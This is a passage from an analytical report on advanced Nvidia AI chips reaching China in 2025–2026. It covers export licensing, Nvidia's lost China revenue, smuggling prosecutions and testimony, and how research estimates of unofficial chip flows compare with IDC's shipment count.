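The US government has since tightened the rules for renting, requiring licences from 19 November 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule came too late to affect the first-half figures. It might raise demand for chips inside China if companies lose the use of those abroad, or make it harder for Nvidia to sell to some Southeast Asian cloud providers.

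### The cost to Nvidia

China provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 and 7% in the half-year to July 2026. Most of that drop in share came from growth elsewhere. China revenue fell by $1.2 billion between the first halves of fiscal 2026 and 2027, while revenue from the rest of the world more than doubled, from $77.2 billion to $165.4 billion.

In November, Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. In August, it had forecast $108.0 billion for that quarter, assuming no sales of data-center processors to China (Nvidia, 2026). Its outlook for the quarter to January 2027 is $130.0 billion and is based on the same assumption, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia was excluding these sales at least as early as February 2026, when it forecast $78.0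 billion for the April quarter (Nvidia, 2026).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, repeatedly gave a much larger figure for Nvidia's potential business in China. 凤凰网 reports his complaint that US policy had forced Nvidia to hand a Chinese AI chip market worth $50 billion to Huawei. On the August 2025 earnings call, he had described the $50 billion as what Nvidia itself could sell in China that year if it were free to offer competitive products, and he expected the opportunity to grow by about 50% a year.

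For 2026, $50 billion is a reasonable estimate of the whole Chinese accelerator market. IDC expects Chinese buyers to receive nearly 4.8 million accelerators that year, and Huawei's expected revenue implies an average price of about $10,500, which would make them worth about $50 billion. Huawei's gain from Nvidia's absence would be less than a quarter of that, because its expected revenue is $12 billion and it would have sold some of those chips anyway.

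The $50 billion figure is harder to defend as an estimate of Nvidia's lost sales. The company's China revenue from all products was half that in the year to January 2025. Nvidia expected to lose $8.0 billion of H20 sales in one quarter of 2025, which would be $32 billion over a year. To reach $50 billion, Nvidia would have needed permission to sell much more powerful chips, and the Chinese government would have had to let companies buy them.

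The loss is smaller still when Nvidia can't make enough chips for its other customers. On the August 2026 call, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth in the following fiscal year, but that Nvidia expected only about 70% because supply was short. Factory capacity not used for China can make chips for other customers, and those sales are currently more profitable. Nvidia has been unable to pass on to customers any of the 25% tariff on China-bound H200s, and Kress said these shipments lowered the company's overall profit margin.

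Nvidia could lose more in later years if Chinese developers move to other companies' chips. In its quarterly filings, Nvidia warns that demand for its products could fall if developers run open-source AI models mainly on competitors' hardware. Several leading open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head make accelerators that could run them.

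## Evidence of chips reaching China through unofficial channels

Chips arriving through unofficial channels could explain part of the gap between IDC's count and Nvidia's sales to China, because Nvidia normally records sales of those chips under other countries. Licensed H200s account for at most 33,000 of the 678,000 units. If the unlicensed trade continued in 2026 at the pace given by the most detailed research estimate for 2025, it might add about 140,000 chips in half a year, within a range of 55,000 to 375,000. Nobody has measured the pace in 2026. The research estimates end with December 2025, and every shipment that US prosecutors have publicly dated took place before 2026.

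### Prosecutions and pleas

The largest case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert an American manufacturer's servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the men's direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors said at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 but gave no firm figure for the rest. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer. One defendant, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty in April 2026. Another, a broker, signed a plea agreement in September.

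On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the case, alleging that the executive worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. They also allege that the Super Micro co-founder arranged for Megaspeed to receive more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

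Comparing these sums with IDC's count requires converting dollars into chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the $2.5 billion as about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or roughly $31,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price. At that rate, $510 million is about 16,000 chips in a few weeks. But the full $2.5 billion, spread over two years, averages only 20,000 chips per half-year, or 3% of IDC's 678,000.

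The clearest proof comes from a smaller case in Texas, where a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That would be about 5,000 chips at the same price per chip, but Epoch AI concludes from the plea deal that 1,776 reached China. Two other men charged in the investigation have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports.

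Prosecutors in Taiwan brought indictments over servers with the B300. Morales (2026) reports in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* that authorities stopped 56 servers from one group of 64, but that 74 in all reached China. If each held eight chips, that is 592 chips. But the reported value of $4 million to $5 million per server seems far too high for eight chips and is closer to the price of a full rack of 72. If each of the 74 was a full rack, the total would be about 5,300 chips.

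| Made public | Place | Chips | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Florida | A100 | 400 exported; shipments of H100s and H200s stopped | Four people charged |
| December 2025 | Texas | H100, H200 | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
| March 2026, widened in December | New York | Various, including B200 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | One plea agreement; otherwise allegations |
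| March 2026 | Georgia | Controlled chips, model not named | Orders for 1,250 servers, none completed | Three people charged |
| About October 2026 | California | Controlled Nvidia components | Over $300 million | Company owner arrested |
| December 2026 | Taiwan | B300 | 74 servers said to have reached China | Indictments |

The Florida figures come from the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), and the Georgia figures from its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Law360 reported the California arrest in *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At Epoch AI's rate, the alleged $300 million corresponds to a little under 10,000 chips.

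Court cases are a poor measure of the total flow. They include only what investigators found, and charges tend to follow shipments by a year or more, so the lack of dated cases from 2026 is almost no guide to how many chips arrived that year. The sums can also overstate deliveries. The Georgia case involved a $170 million order, but prosecutors have not alleged that any of the chips reached China.

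### Nvidia's denials and its change of position

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a pocket or a backpack, according to a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren linked such remarks to the US government's decision to license Nvidia's sales to China, according to a Reuters story carried by Banks's office (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

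Weight was never a very strong argument against smuggling. The two-ton system is a rack of 72 chips, while an eight-chip server weighs well under 200 kilograms and travels as ordinary freight. Most of the American cases concern servers or loose chips. If the Taiwanese machines were full racks, then full racks have reached China too.

Huang also had a reason to play down diversion in 2025, since Nvidia was lobbying against tighter export controls. His later testimony is more credible because it went against his interest. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had resigned in mid-November, and Nvidia had reinstated him days before the hearing. NPR describes the testimony as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026)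 reports that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

Jensen Huang's written account of Megaspeed changed within two days, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). He told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, and conceded that no company alone could stop smuggling. Neither statement gives a number of chips, so the testimony establishes that diversion happens but not whether it involves thousands or hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

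Nvidia's checks seem to stop some orders. The big Georgia order failed after the chips' maker, which prosecutors don't name, could not verify the buyer in Thailand. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, according to NPR. However, Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials found gaps in the company's due diligence. How much Nvidia knew is also in dispute. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told the company. The dispute matters for Nvidia's legal position but has little bearing on the count, which includes chips whether or not their maker knew where they were going.

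### Blackwell chips on the Chinese market

A July 2025 Financial Times investigation, based on documents and people familiar with the deals, found B200s openly for sale in China within weeks of the H20 licence requirement. Chinese distributors began selling the chip to data centers for Chinese AI groups in May, and at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered the country after the controls tightened, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. One seller accounted for almost $400 million of that total. The B200 was the most sought-after model and was "widely available". Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, a little over half of them B200s.

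Earlier reports described a market of many small sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Many of the sellers in the Journal's report had only dozens of chips at a time, but one vendor told the Times of a single order for 2,000.

Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia counted about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The allegation that chips were diverted to China rests on this gap of about 50,000. Some of those chips could have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed could have sold them outside China.

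A reader who adds up the figures from these sources may count the same chip twice. The Financial Times often saw Super Micro servers on sale in China during the weeks when prosecutors say Super Micro servers were arriving there, so its $1 billion figure and the prosecutors' $510 million may overlap heavily. Several brokers may also advertise the same server, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate their stock. Journalists mostly find sellers who are looking for customers, and a large company that arranges its own supply is much harder to detect.

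Other reports show that Chinese companies have gained access to chips, but not that the chips are in China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that obtained advanced Nvidia chips and leased or sold some of them in Southeast Asia. IDC's figures for China should not include those chips unless they were later moved to China.

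### Estimates of the yearly flow

Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 controlled chips reached China in 2025, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 751,000. Its estimate for 2024 is 169,000, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000. Epoch AI combines the results of two methods to get these figures, giving one more weight than the other.

The first calculation starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI added up the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips, excluding attempts known to have failed. It then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may have gone elsewhere, and increased it to account for undetected cases. For illustration, if half of the 157,000 chips reached China and made up a quarter of the real flow, the two-year total would be 314,000. The total would be 785,000 if they made up a tenth of the flow, and about 98,000 if they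 made up four-fifths.

The result therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI's central value is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 130,000 of the 157,000 alleged chips. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. The two cases looked separate when Epoch AI wrote in April 2026, but the December indictment raises the chance that some chips appear in both.

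The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed between 20 and 200 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. If 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips and together handled 82% of the trade, the total would be about 183,000 chips a year. The total could be several times larger because the range for each seller's volume is so wide.

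The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used this second method to estimate that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10% (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from the CNAS figure and projected 216,000 chips for 2025. The three estimates are fairly close, but they share methods and rely on many of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

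### The estimates against 678,000

Epoch AI's best-known figure is a total of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled through the end of 2025. This is a cumulative measure of computing power, in which a B200 counts for more than one H100, so it is not directly comparable with IDC's 678,000, which counts units over six months. The right comparison for IDC's figure is half of the yearly chip counts.

| Estimate | Year | Chips in the year (90% range) | Half of that | As a share of 678,000 |
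|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 70,000 (10,000–400,000) | 10% (1–59%) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 85,000 (33,000–220,000) | 12% (5–32%) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 108,000 (62,000–194,000) | 16% (9–29%) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 140,000 (55,000–376,000) | 21% (8–55%) |

The most reasonable central estimate is that unofficial chips made up about a fifth of IDC's count, provided that IDC counted them at all. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, unofficial supply and the licensed H200s together would leave some 270,000 units unexplained. To account for everything except those H200s, unofficial supply would have to reach about 1.3 million chips a year, roughly 70% above the top of that range.

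Half of the 2025 figure could be too low or too high an estimate for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate rose by 66% from 2024 to 2025. Another rise of that size would mean about 232,000 chips in that period, or 34% of IDC's count. Chinese buyers had few H20s and almost no H200s in those months, which gave them a strong incentive to use unofficial channels. But the arrests and investigations had disrupted several large operations, and Epoch AI expected this might reduce the flow.

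At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would have brought Nvidia about $4.2 billion. That is 2.6% of its Data Center revenue for the half-year, which is still too small a share to stand out. In another letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked in June 2026 whether Nvidia's audit committee considered diversion "totaling billions of dollars" a material risk. But because its chips were in short supply, Nvidia would probably have lost little revenue by refusing such sales.

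A fifth of the units could provide much more than a fifth of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s and the rest were older Hopper chips. At the published 16-bit speeds, 70,000 B200s and 70,000 H100s would provide about 227 exaflops. That would equal the total computing power of the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 if they were all Ascend 910Bs, or half the total if they were all 910Cs.

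### Whether IDC could see these chips

A tracker that relied on server makers' sales records would miss many of the chips that reach China unofficially. In the Super Micro case, documents allegedly named the Southeast Asian company as the end user. IDC would then have counted those servers in Southeast Asia rather than China, even if the manufacturer reported every sale accurately.

IDC would have a better chance of counting smuggled chips if it asked people in China. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, so distributors can advertise them fairly openly, and Epoch AI estimates that 57% to 96% of the smuggled chips pass through such sellers or brokers. Data-center operators and Chinese server makers could also tell IDC what they have installed, though those that depend on American suppliers have good reason not to disclose B200s. IDC does not mention the B200 or B300, so it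 is unclear whether it counted them.

IDC's figures for 2025 don't show whether its count of 2.2 million Nvidia units includes chips that reached China through unofficial channels. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 such chips would be only 13% of that count, or 34% at the top of Epoch's range. IDC could have included all of them or none without the total looking obviously wrong.

If IDC missed all 140,000 chips, Nvidia's units for the first half of 2026 would rise from 678,000 to 818,000 and its share from 34% to 38%. If the same number had also gone uncounted a year earlier, the year-on-year fall in units would be 39% instead of 44%. None of the 678,000 chips IDC counted would then have come through unofficial channels, so licence-free cards and older stock would have to account for nearly all of them.
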